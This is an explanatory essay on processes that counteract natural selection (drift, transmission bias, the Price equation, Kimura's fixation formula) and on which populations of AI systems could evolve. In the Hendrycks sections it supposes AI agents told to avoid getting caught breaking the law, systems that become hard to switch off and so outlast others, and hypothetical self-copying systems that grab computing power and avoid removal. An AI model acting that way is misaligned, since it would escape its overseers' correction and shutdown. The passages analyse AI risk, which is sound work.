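# Processes that counteract or outweigh natural selection, and which of them could act on AI systems

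## Natural selection and the other causes of evolutionary change

Evolution is change in the heritable traits of a population over generations. Natural selection is the part of that change that happens because variants with some heritable traits leave more copies than others, without anyone choosing them. It is one of several causes of evolution, and the others can slow it, cancel it or push a population the opposite way. People often treat "natural selection" as another word for evolution because it explains why organisms fit their surroundings so well.

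Three of these other causes are standard in textbooks. Random drift is change in the frequency of variants due to chance differences in which ones leave copies. Mutation, defined broadly enough to cover more than DNA, is any heritable change that arises in copying or modification, whether random or designed. Gene flow is the entry of variants from other populations. Biologists still disagree about how much each cause explains. In *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, Lynch (2007) complained that most of his colleagues interpret virtually all biodiversity as adaptation, even though many features of genomes are hard to explain without drift and mutation.

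The question of what counteracts natural selection has recently become relevant to AI. AI systems increasingly help design their successors, and in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects this to lead to a form of evolution in which the traits of later systems depend on which earlier ones left descendants. Some writers fear that selection would then favour traits harmful to people. That outcome depends partly on which other processes act on the population of AI systems, and evolutionary theory provides tools to study them.

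### Lewontin's three conditions

The most cited statement of what natural selection requires is in *The Units of Selection* (1970), where the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population differ from one another (variation), those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve as long as all three hold.

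The conditions do not require inheritance to be genetic. Offspring could resemble their parents through chromosomes, other contents of the cell or culture. The conditions also do not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. Lewontin's simplest example was a set of test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced new variants, some of which were copied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled in 1.0 minutes.

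Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves. It depends on the environment as well as the variant, as the RNA experiment shows. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional fitness advantage or disadvantage of one variant relative to another. A variant that leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 its rival leaves has s = 0.2.

Where generations overlap, counting offspring can mislead, so fitness has to be measured as a rate. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes two types of organism that each split into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. The faster type multiplies by 2 each day and the slower type by the square root of 2, about 1.41, so the faster type takes over.

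Godfrey-Smith also corrects Lewontin's third condition by arguing that the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. If height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, the next generation will be taller. This holds even if the tall and short members of that generation reproduce equally, in which case fitness is not inherited. Lewontin's later wording of the condition requires only that the trait be heritable.

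None of these conditions distinguishes natural from artificial selection. In artificial selection, or breeding, people decide which variants to copy, for example by sowing seed from the heaviest ears or mating the calmest dogs. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice play a causal role in many cases that biologists call natural. This is right for prediction, because a breeder's preferences affect a population only through the number of copies each variant leaves. But the distinction matters a good deal for whether people can steer an evolving population. In Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors, for instance, humans set each system's fitness by allocating computing resources but do not control which successors it designs.

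A population can satisfy all three conditions and still not change. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which the trait is wealth. Twelve individuals are split evenly among three levels of wealth. Two of the richest leave two offspring each, two of the poorest leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Wealth is strongly heritable, with a slope of 0.74 relating offspring wealth to parental wealth. But two of the rich parents each have a child one level down, and so do two parents in the middle. The offspring are also split evenly among the three levels, because this downward bias in inheritance exactly cancels the selection for wealth.

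### The Price equation

To see such cancellations one needs an equation with a separate place for each effect. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, supplied it around 1970. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives, with the notation slightly simplified, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, such as height, and z̄ is the population average of z. Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring. Relative fitness, w, is the number of offspring a parent leaves divided by the population average. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait value and the average among its own offspring. Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over all parents.

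Cov(w, z) is the selection term, which is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(wΔz) is the transmission term. Transmission is the passing of traits from parent to copy, including any change on the way. Each parent's Δz is weighted by its fitness, so a parent with no offspring adds nothing to this term.

If a parent with trait value z and relative fitness w makes up a share q of the population, its offspring make up a share qw of the next generation and have an average trait value of z + Δz. The new mean is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all parents, and the old mean is the sum of qz. The change in the mean is therefore E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). The first two terms together equal Cov(w, z) because relative fitness averages 1.

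Suppose half of a population of 1,000 has a trait that raises fitness from 1.0 to 1.2. If z = 1 for carriers of the trait and z = 0 for the others, z̄ is the trait's frequency. The 500 carriers leave 600 copies and the 500 others leave 500. With perfect copying, carriers would make up 600 of 1,100, or 54.5%, so selection adds 4.5 percentage points. But if 10% of the carriers' copies lose the trait, 60 fewer copies have it, which subtracts 5.5 percentage points. The trait's frequency therefore falls from 50% to 49.1% (540 of 1,100), even though the trait raises fitness by 20%.

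The result depends on the trait's starting frequency. With the same fitnesses and the same rate of loss, a trait that began at 10% would rise to 10.6% in one generation. The two terms balance at 40%, so the trait spreads below that frequency and declines above it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) makes the general point that the relative strength of selection and transmission shifts as the population evolves in response to them. A claim that one force is stronger therefore often needs to specify the frequency at which it holds.

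Some critics think the equation is empty because it follows from definitions alone. Van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing on its own, but replies that a child learning football does need to know what counts as winning. His reply seems fair, since the equation defines selection and separates it from everything else that changes an average. But a forecast needs further assumptions about future fitness and copying, as the figure of 40% did.

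### Fisher's theorem and mean fitness

One might expect selection at least to make a population fitter on average. The best-known result on the subject, the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, appears to promise this. Harris derives a version of it from the Price equation by letting the trait be fitness itself. Write f for the number of copies a variant leaves and f̄ for the population average, so that relative fitness is f/f̄. Put f in the place of z. The selection term becomes Cov(f/f̄, f), which is the variance of f divided by f̄. If there is no mutation, and each variant keeps the same fitness from one generation to the next, offspring have exactly the fitness of their parents and the transmission term is zero. Then:

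Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness can only rise or stay the same. It rises faster the more the members of the population differ in fitness, and it stops rising when they all have the highest fitness that was present at the start. Selection cannot raise it further without mutation.

The guarantee no longer holds when mutation is included. In the population of 1,000, mean fitness begins at 1.1, and selection alone would raise it by 0.0091, to about 1.109. But 10% of the carriers' copies lose the trait, which lowers mean fitness by 0.0109, so it ends at about 1.098, slightly below its starting value. Harris expects the mutation term to be negative in biological systems generally, since most mutations reduce fitness.

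Mean fitness can also fail to rise because the environment changes, and the population itself often changes it. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that Fisher framed his theorem with this in mind and that most readers misunderstood him for forty years. Fisher divided the total change in mean fitness into two parts. One is the change due to natural selection, measured as if the environment stayed constant. The other is the change due to the environment, which for Fisher included the rest of the population's genes and competitors that are also becoming better adapted. His theorem concerns only the first part. Fisher reasoned that the second part is usually negative and about as large as the first, because a population whose average growth rate stayed above zero would overrun the world, and one whose rate stayed below zero would die out.

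Biologists disagree about whether it makes sense to credit selection with a gain that never appears in the total. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares Fisher's procedure to isolating gravity from the friction and constraints that also shape a body's path, and concedes that other biologists find this profoundly misleading. Nobody in the dispute defends the popular reading that selection must make populations ever fitter. Fisher began his book with the sentence "Natural Selection is not Evolution".

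### Three ways selection can fail to determine the outcome

*An opposing process is stronger.* Fitness differences exist and heredity works, but something else changes the population faster. The loss of the trait in copying was one such process, and a steady inflow of variants from elsewhere can have the same effect. (The Price equation assigns every offspring to a parent, so it covers gene flow only if the newcomers' parents are counted as part of the population.) Frank's article on selection and transmission compares the two effects by dividing the size of the selection term by that of the transmission term when they have opposite signs. In the population of 1,000, the ratio is 4.5 to 5.5, or about 0.83. Any ratio below 1 means that the transmission term outweighs the selection term.

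Selection at a lower level can counteract selection at a higher one. Frank notes that in certain yeasts, mitochondria with shortened genomes replicate faster than those with full ones. They can spread inside a cell while reducing the fitness of the yeast that carries them. In an account of selection among whole yeasts, this competition within the cell appears as a bias in transmission. The bias has more weight when more rounds of copying take place within each individual or group for every round of selection between them.

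*Noise is larger than the fitness difference.* Suppose half of a population that stays at 100 has a trait with a 1% fitness advantage (s = 0.01). In one generation, selection should raise the trait's frequency by about a quarter of a percentage point, but chance in who reproduces will typically move it by about five points, up or down. In a population of a million, chance typically moves it by only a twentieth of a point, so selection dominates. Unlike chance, selection pushes in the same direction every generation, so comparing the two over a single generation understates selection's effect. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the probability that a variant eventually replaces all others.

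It is hard to tell selection from chance after the event, because a trait whose carriers were merely lucky also has a positive covariance with fitness. Gardner therefore uses expected fitness, averaged over everything that might have happened, instead of the number of offspring actually left. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed a similar split between expected and actual fitness. Godfrey-Smith objects that the actual number can match the expected one by accident, so a match does not show how the number came about. He asks instead whether differences in the trait helped cause differences in reproduction. Expected fitness is more useful for forecasting, but Godfrey-Smith's causal test seems better for explaining why a trait is common today. He admits, however, that the causal facts may be hard to know.

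*Selection has no heritable difference in fitness to act on.* Price showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope that relates fitness to the trait, so it is zero if either is zero. All members of the population may be alike, perhaps because one variant has already replaced the rest, or they may differ in ways that don't affect how many copies they leave. Even a large selection term produces no lasting change if offspring do not resemble their parents. In these cases selection is ineffective rather than outweighed, and even a very weak bias in copying, or chance alone, can determine which traits become common.

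When selection does not determine an outcome, the result may be good or bad. Selection increases whatever leaves more copies, which need not benefit the organism or anyone else. Lewontin described tumour growth as natural selection among cells, in which fast-dividing lines crowd out normal tissue, and radiation and chemotherapy as ways to lower the relative fitness of those lines. A patient is better off if selection among those cells fails. In yeast, however, selection among whole cells favours those with working mitochondria, and the yeast is worse off when faster copying inside the cell outweighs that selection.

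## Which populations of AI systems could evolve

The best-known argument that natural selection will change AI systems for the worse comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish.

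"Selfish" here describes behaviour and implies no motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. On Hendrycks's account, a system that automates a task and leaves people without work has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human.

### Hendrycks's argument

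Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI systems. He expects variation because armies, firms and individuals will want AI systems for different purposes, and because a group of different models usually predicts better than a single one. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that each generation resemble the last in some way. Developers can copy a system, modify it or train a new one to imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

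Fitness differs because people adopt some systems more widely than others. Useful systems spread, but systems that only appear useful may spread too. A system that has become awkward to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

Hendrycks argues that competition then determines which traits spread. Suppose one company instructs its AI agents never to break the law, and another instructs its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy them. Companies that check every decision fall behind those that delegate decisions to AI. Eventually AI systems design their successors, generations become very short, and the original designers' intentions matter less and less. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop this process.

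People choose which AI systems to copy, so one could object that the selection is artificial. Hendrycks answers that competition leaves people little choice, and he is willing to call nearly all industrial AI development natural selection. This stretches the term, because a manager who picks the most profitable model is still selecting artificially, with profit as the criterion, and a law that binds all competitors could change that criterion. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reject his answer by comparing AI development with the domestication of animals.

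The three conditions also support a weaker conclusion than Hendrycks draws from them. He is right that they turn the risk from AI into "a question of degree", but they do not determine the degree. In Brandon's wealth example, all three conditions held, but a bias in inheritance cancelled selection. Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of the conditions that rules out such a bias, but he shows that AI systems meet the looser version in his main text, which requires only some similarity between generations.

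### Cowen's complaint and later models

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks's argument had no formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, he wrote, and he could not see why Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% without building one. Cowen wanted a model which assumes that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. It would also assume that people can use the contracts from principal-agent theory, which tie an agent's rewards to how well it serves whoever hired it. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would lower their fitness.

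Some models now exist. Harris's model of self-designing AI systems comes close to Cowen's first assumption, since humans in it allocate computing resources to the systems they prefer. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, start from something simpler. Each member of a lineage takes action A with probability f and action B otherwise. In each generation the environment rewards A with probability p and B otherwise. Members that took the rewarded action leave m offspring and the rest leave none. Because everyone faces the same environment, a lineage that always takes A dies out the first time the environment rewards B. Long-run growth is highest when f equals p, and any other f reduces the expected logarithm of growth per generation by

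R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If m = 2 and p = 0.8, a lineage with f = 0.5 loses half its members each generation and the rest double, so it stays the same size. For the same m and p, a lineage with f = 0.8 grows by about 21% per generation in the long run.

Lo and Zhao then compare how fast a population approaches the best f after the environment changes. With natural selection alone this can take arbitrarily long, because carriers of the best behaviour may start out very rare and need time to multiply. The population adapts faster if individuals learn and pass on what they learned. If learning is effective enough, it adapts faster still when individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. But if they test the variants against the wrong target, more searching brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

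None of this shows that selection favours selfishness in general. What spreads depends on what the environment rewards and what the agents test for. The model is only a partial answer to Cowen, because its environment contains no users choosing between AI systems. In a companion paper, Lo and Zhao let human and artificial populations interact and study when selection produces artificial behaviour that benefits humans.

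### Four populations

Any model of how AI systems evolve has to specify what reproduces. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) points out that we can't talk about heritability and fitness without knowing which individual is the parent of which. Hendrycks's term "AIs" covers several things that reproduce in different ways. A company that runs a popular model on thousands of servers makes thousands of exact copies of it, but the company may train its next model without using any of them.

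**Frontier models** are the most capable models of the day, and a few developers produce them. Successive models form lineages, but a new model often inherits its predecessor's training recipe more than its weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, counts training from scratch with reused architectures and datasets as a form of modification. Variation comes from engineers' decisions, new data and chance events in training. Developers also imitate each other, so a model can inherit traits from a rival's product. Each new model is one generation, and its developer decides what to carry over, taking customers, competitors and governments into account.

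**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download them and train them further. The ancestry of many of these models can be traced. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and traced how traits passed from base models to their derivatives. Models in the same family resembled each other significantly. The easiest way to count a model's offspring is to count the models derived from it. By this measure, a model that millions of people download but nobody modifies has no offspring.

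**Programs and agents in automated search.** AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database and shows it to a large language model, which proposes edits. The evaluator scores the edited program, called the child, which then joins the database. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how the database ranks programs by measures such as score and diversity, and deletes some when it is full. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve also preserves variety by dividing the programs into separate "islands" and by using MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type, such as the best in each range of lengths. Only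 the programs evolve, because the language model does not change during the search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with one simple agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. In each round, their system chose a parent at random, favoring agents with higher test scores and fewer children so far. The parent examined records of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code to produce a child. The child then attempted 10 programming tasks. Children that could no longer edit code were discarded, while the rest attempted 50 more tasks and joined a permanent archive. The strongest agents attempted 200 tasks in all, because scores on small samples were noisy.

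After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. Always copying the current best agent might have ended that lineage, but every archived agent kept some chance of reproducing. When Zhang and colleagues modified only the latest working agent instead, the results were worse.

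People still write the selection rule in most successors of this system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by measuring the performance of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure by which they improve themselves, but its main experiments use a fixed, handmade rule for choosing parents. It reports only a preliminary test of improving that rule automatically.

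Lineages in automated search are still short compared with the millions or billions of AI generations that Hendrycks imagines within a human lifetime. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with 100 rounds in each. The best program was typically six generations from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming. Most of the effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

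**Self-copying systems.** An AI system that copied itself to new computers without human supervision would be the AI system most like a wild organism. Evolving populations of such systems are still hypothetical. Each copy would need the weights and the software to run them, and variation would come mainly from changes the systems made to themselves. Nobody would decide which systems to copy, so their numbers would depend on how much computing power they could obtain and how well they avoided removal.

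Programmers have built self-copying programs for decades, and this artificial-life research suggests that copying alone is not enough for long-term evolution. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) lists among the requirements individuals that reproduce robustly and mutations that lead from one viable individual to another. In Core War, an early example of self-copying programs, programs could overwrite each other freely. Later designs restricted this, and evolution continued for much longer in them.

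Some writers think a population could exist even inside a single autonomous system. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* argues that such a system would have to keep replacing worn-out hardware, and that selection would favour the pieces of code and hardware that helped get themselves reproduced. The argument assumes the system can make its own parts without people.

| Population | Copied material | Source of variation | One generation | What decides copying |
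|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Architectures, data and training methods; sometimes weights | Engineers' decisions, new data, chance in training | A new model | Developers, under pressure from customers, rivals and governments |
| Open-weight models | Weights | Further training and merging by many users | A derivative model | Anyone who downloads a model and builds on it |
| Programs and agents in automated search | Code, while the language model stays fixed | Edits by a language model | An edited child program or agent | An evaluator and a selection rule, usually the work of people |
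| Self-copying systems (hypothetical) | Weights and the software that runs them | Self-modification and rare copying errors | A working copy on another computer | No person; success in obtaining computing power and avoiding removal |

### Darwinian spaces

One can stretch the word "Darwinian" to cover all four populations. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the sensible point that, for culture, the question is how useful the label is. Godfrey-Smith's book offers a way to answer by degree, placing populations in a "Darwinian space" whose axes are properties that affect how selection works. Paradigm cases can evolve new and useful structures, while marginal cases only partly resemble evolution by natural selection. Three axes matter most here.

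*Fidelity of heredity* is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Selection requires high fidelity, but if fidelity is perfect, variants must come from another source. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases because they spread at different rates but do not mutate.

*Smoothness of the fitness landscape* is the extent to which small changes in traits produce only small changes in fitness. A population can improve by many small steps on a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one, an offspring slightly different from a successful parent may fail completely.

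*Dependence on intrinsic features* is how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than its circumstances. A deer that outruns wolves because of its long legs scores high on this axis, while one that survives because lightning struck its neighbour instead scores low.

Godfrey-Smith's full list also includes the abundance of variation and the strength of competition within the population, and he calls it incomplete. When precise measurement fails, he suggests scoring populations only as high, intermediate or low. In her review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, O'Connor (2012) doubts that even this always works. A fitness landscape that is half flat and half rugged could have the same average smoothness as one that is moderately smooth throughout, though populations would evolve differently on the two. Computer code is an example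 of this problem, because rewording a comment does not affect how a program runs, but deleting a bracket can break it.

With that caution, the four populations might score as follows.

| Population | Fidelity of heredity | Smoothness of landscape | Dependence on intrinsic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Intermediate | Uncertain | Intermediate |
| Open-weight models | High | Intermediate | Intermediate |
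| Programs and agents in automated search | Intermediate to high | Low | High |
| Self-copying systems | Very high unless they modify themselves | Unknown | Unknown |

Copying is most accurate when the thing copied is a digital file. A derivative of an open-weight model begins as an exact copy and usually changes only moderately. A frontier model trained from scratch can keep its predecessor's architecture but lose many of its quirks. In automated search, unedited lines of code are copied exactly, but programs can also resemble each other because the editing model keeps writing the same code. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a search were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run. A trait that many programs share may therefore reflect the editing model's tendencies more than selection.

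Automated search scores low on smoothness because, in the same runs, a few edits produced large gains and long stretches of edits produced none. Frontier models are harder to score. Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to change by large designed leaps, and a designer who can leap from one peak to another has less need for a smooth path between them.

Intrinsic features matter most in automated search, because an evaluator runs each program and scores what it does. They are not the only influence in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose test scores are noisy and whose selection rule also considers how many children an agent has. Circumstances matter more for commercial models, as they did for web browsers, Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer long benefited from Microsoft's monopoly, because some websites required it and users could not remove it. A frontier model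 that comes preinstalled in popular software has a similar advantage.

Open-weight models therefore look like the most Darwinian of the existing populations, with abundant variation and faithful copying, although people choose which of them to build on. Boudry and Friederich think this human choice matters more than any of the three axes. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and that selfish traits need not evolve when those agents prefer docile systems. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be very dangerous. But on their account, the directing agents may also be AI systems that redesign themselves. Such a population could be far from a paradigm case of natural selection and still be outside human control.

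## Random drift

Whether chance or selection prevails over many generations depends on how large the population and the fitness difference are. Geneticists work out which will prevail by starting from a model that Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and early 1930s.

### The Wright–Fisher model

The model follows a population of fixed size N. Each new generation replaces the entire previous one, and each new member copies a parent picked at random from all N, so a parent may be copied several times or not at all. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, notes that the model ignores selection, mutation and nearly all biological detail. It therefore isolates the effect of chance.

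If a variant has frequency p, its number of copies among the N in the next generation follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The frequency does not change on average, but in any one generation it typically moves by √(p(1 − p)/N), which is five percentage points when N = 100 and p = 0.5.

A variant with a single copy has probability (1 − 1/N)^N of leaving no copies in the next generation, which is about 37% unless N is very small. Without mutation or gene flow, a lost variant cannot return. Eventually all variants but one disappear, and the remaining one reaches fixation. Each of the N original members has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, so a single new variant that has no effect on fitness (a neutral variant) reaches fixation with probability 1/N.

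The model also predicts how fast diversity disappears. Let H be the probability that two different members of the population, picked at random, carry different variants. Two members of the next generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, and then they are identical. Otherwise they have different parents, who differ from each other with probability H. So H shrinks by the factor (1 − 1/N) each generation, and after t generations

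H(t) = (1 − 1/N)^t × H(0)

In a population of size N, diversity halves about every 0.7N generations. That is about seven generations in a population of ten and about 700,000 in a population of a million.

### Kimura's fixation probability

In 1962 Motoo Kimura published a formula that includes selection. For a population whose members each have one parent, the probability that a single new variant with selection coefficient s reaches fixation is approximately

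P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

When N = 10, a variant with a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) has a 10.9% chance of fixation, compared with 10% for a neutral variant, so the advantage hardly matters. When N = 10,000, its chance is 2%, compared with 0.01% for a neutral variant, so the advantage makes fixation about 200 times more likely. Even in the large population, 98% of such variants disappear, most of them while they are still rare and can be lost because a few carriers happen to leave no offspring.

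Chance dominates when 2N|s| is well below 1. Because 1 − e^(−x) is close to x when x is close to zero, the numerator of Kimura's formula is then about 2s and the denominator about 2Ns. The s cancels, leaving about 1/N, the probability for a neutral variant. If 2Ns is well above 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the probability is about 2s, however large the population.

The formula also covers harmful variants, for which s is negative. The table gives the chance of fixation as a multiple of the chance for a neutral variant, assuming that s itself is small.

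| 2N\|s\| | Helpful variant | Harmful variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.0005 |

Drift makes selection less effective at removing harmful variants and spreading helpful ones, without favouring either. Since most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, a small population tends to accumulate damage.

### Effective population size

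Real populations rarely match the Wright–Fisher model, mainly because some members leave many more copies than random picking would give them. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of a Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one.

Suppose that in a population of 100, one parent leaves 50 copies, 50 parents leave one each and the other 49 leave none. The next generation contains 4,950 possible pairs, and in 1,225 of them both members have the same parent. The probability of a shared parent is therefore 24.7%. In a Wright–Fisher population this probability is 1/N, so Ne is 1/0.247, or about 4. In general, if V is the variance in the number of copies per parent, then

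Ne = (N − 1)/V

This calculation assumes that the parent left 50 copies by luck. If it left them because of a trait that its offspring inherit, that trait spread by selection. The parent's other traits spread by hitchhiking on the favoured one, which can still resemble luck.

Changes in population size also lower Ne. *Sampling alleles, genetic drift and effective population size* (Januario, Viol and Rabosky, 2024) gives the standard formula, in which Ne is the harmonic mean of the sizes in successive generations. A population that numbers 1,000 for nine generations and 10 for one has an average size of 901 but an effective size of about 92, because the small generation removes diversity that the large ones cannot restore.

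When reproductive success is uneven or population size varies, the rule for when chance dominates uses Ne in place of N. Even if Ne is small, selection can outweigh drift when s is large. *Genome-Wide Effects of Long-Term Divergent Selection* examined chickens that breeders had selected for high or low body weight over dozens of generations. Counting the parents in each generation gave an Ne of about 35. Of the genetic regions already linked to the trait, the one with the smallest effect had s = 0.19, so Ne × s was about 6.6. In simulations with these values, the favoured variant always reached fixation. Many other regions must have had smaller effects, and drift may have decided the outcome in those regions.

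### Buri's fruit flies

The best-known laboratory test of drift is an experiment that Peter Buri published in 1956. He kept fruit flies in small separate cultures and founded each generation with a random sample from the one before. His first series ran for 19 generations in 107 bottles, each with eight males and eight females. Every fly in the first generation had one copy of each of two variants of an eye-colour gene, so he could follow the variants by looking at the flies. Including a second series, he tracked 212 populations, according to Januario and colleagues.

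Flies carry two copies of each gene, so each bottle held 32 copies. *Mechanics of allele-frequency change I* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Utah, compares the results with the rule for the loss of diversity. After one generation of random mating, half the flies should carry both variants. By generation 19, the proportion had fallen to about 0.2. The rule predicts 0.5 × (1 − 1/32)^18, or 0.28, for 32 copies and 0.18 for 18 copies. The curve for 18 copies fits the whole series better. The best fit for the second series was 23 copies.

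Gene frequencies therefore drifted as if each bottle held far fewer gene copies than it did, presumably because some flies had many more surviving offspring than others. The bottles also became more different from one another as diversity within them fell. Selection for one eye colour does not easily explain this pattern, because it would have pushed all the bottles in the same direction.

### Neutral theory and its critics

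Kimura argued in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968) that drift accounts for most of the differences between the DNA of different species. From comparisons of proteins, he estimated that in mammals a change to one DNA letter had spread through the whole population about once every two years. He concluded that most of these changes must have been neutral or nearly so, because if selection had driven them all, an impossible number of animals without the favoured variants would have had to die or fail to reproduce.

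Neutral theory predicts that neutral mutations reach fixation, meaning they spread to the whole population, at a rate that does not depend on population size. In a population of N members that each have one parent, if neutral mutations arise at a rate u per member per generation, Nu new ones appear each generation. Each has a 1/N chance of fixation, so N cancels out and neutral replacements accumulate at rate u.

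In 1973 Tomoko Ohta, Kimura's colleague, extended the theory to slightly harmful mutations. In her version, called the nearly neutral theory, the same mutation can be effectively neutral in one species and not in another. With s = −0.0001, 2Ne|s| is 0.2 when Ne is 1,000 and 200 when Ne is a million. The smaller population will accumulate such mutations almost as if they were neutral, while the larger one will eliminate nearly all of them.

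Michael Lynch later used the same reasoning to explain why selection does not perfect traits. As a trait improves, further improvements tend to bring smaller advantages. Eventually the next advantage is too small for selection to overcome drift, and improvement stops. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. If Ne is 10,000, the barrier is at an advantage of around 1/20,000, or 0.005%. Lynch applied the idea to how accurately cells copy DNA. Bacteria, which have enormous populations, make far fewer errors per DNA letter in each generation than humans do, as expected if the drift barrier limits accuracy.

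In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018), Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued that genome data had refuted the neutral theory. Estimates for fruit flies suggested that selection had favoured about half of the changes in their proteins. In many species, genetic diversity is also lower in parts of the genome that recombine less, where long stretches of DNA pass to offspring together. Drift alone would not produce this pattern, and Kern and Hahn took it as a sign that selection on some sites affects even neutral sites nearby.

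Jensen and colleagues, including Lynch, replied in *The Importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 Years On* (2019) that the neutral theory had always included selection against harmful mutations. Such selection also removes neutral variants near the harmful ones, so even without adaptation it can lower diversity where recombination is rare. Past changes in population size can leave patterns that resemble adaptation too. In species such as humans, most of the genome does not code for proteins, so a high rate of adaptation in proteins would be little evidence about the rest.

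The reply seems more convincing about method than in its defense of the original claim. If half of the protein changes in fruit flies were adaptive, as estimated, then adaptation is more common than Kimura expected. But Jensen and colleagues are right that a researcher needs to know what drift, harmful mutations and population history would produce before attributing a pattern to adaptation. The same precaution applies outside biology. Anthropologists, for instance, compare changes in the popularity of first names with what random copying would produce.

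### Drift among AI models

People copy a few AI models very often and most models never, which suggests a small effective population size. The best data on this come from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of Hugging Face by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg. In one family it describes, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants. Five of its eighteen children were fine-tunes (models that somebody had trained further) and the rest were compressed versions. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own.

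Across the site, the study counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, and about 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. That many fine-tunes form about 18.3 billion pairs, so two picked at random share a parent 0.66% of the time. The rate would be the same in a Wright–Fisher population of about 150, so by this measure the fine-tunes drift as much as a population of that size.

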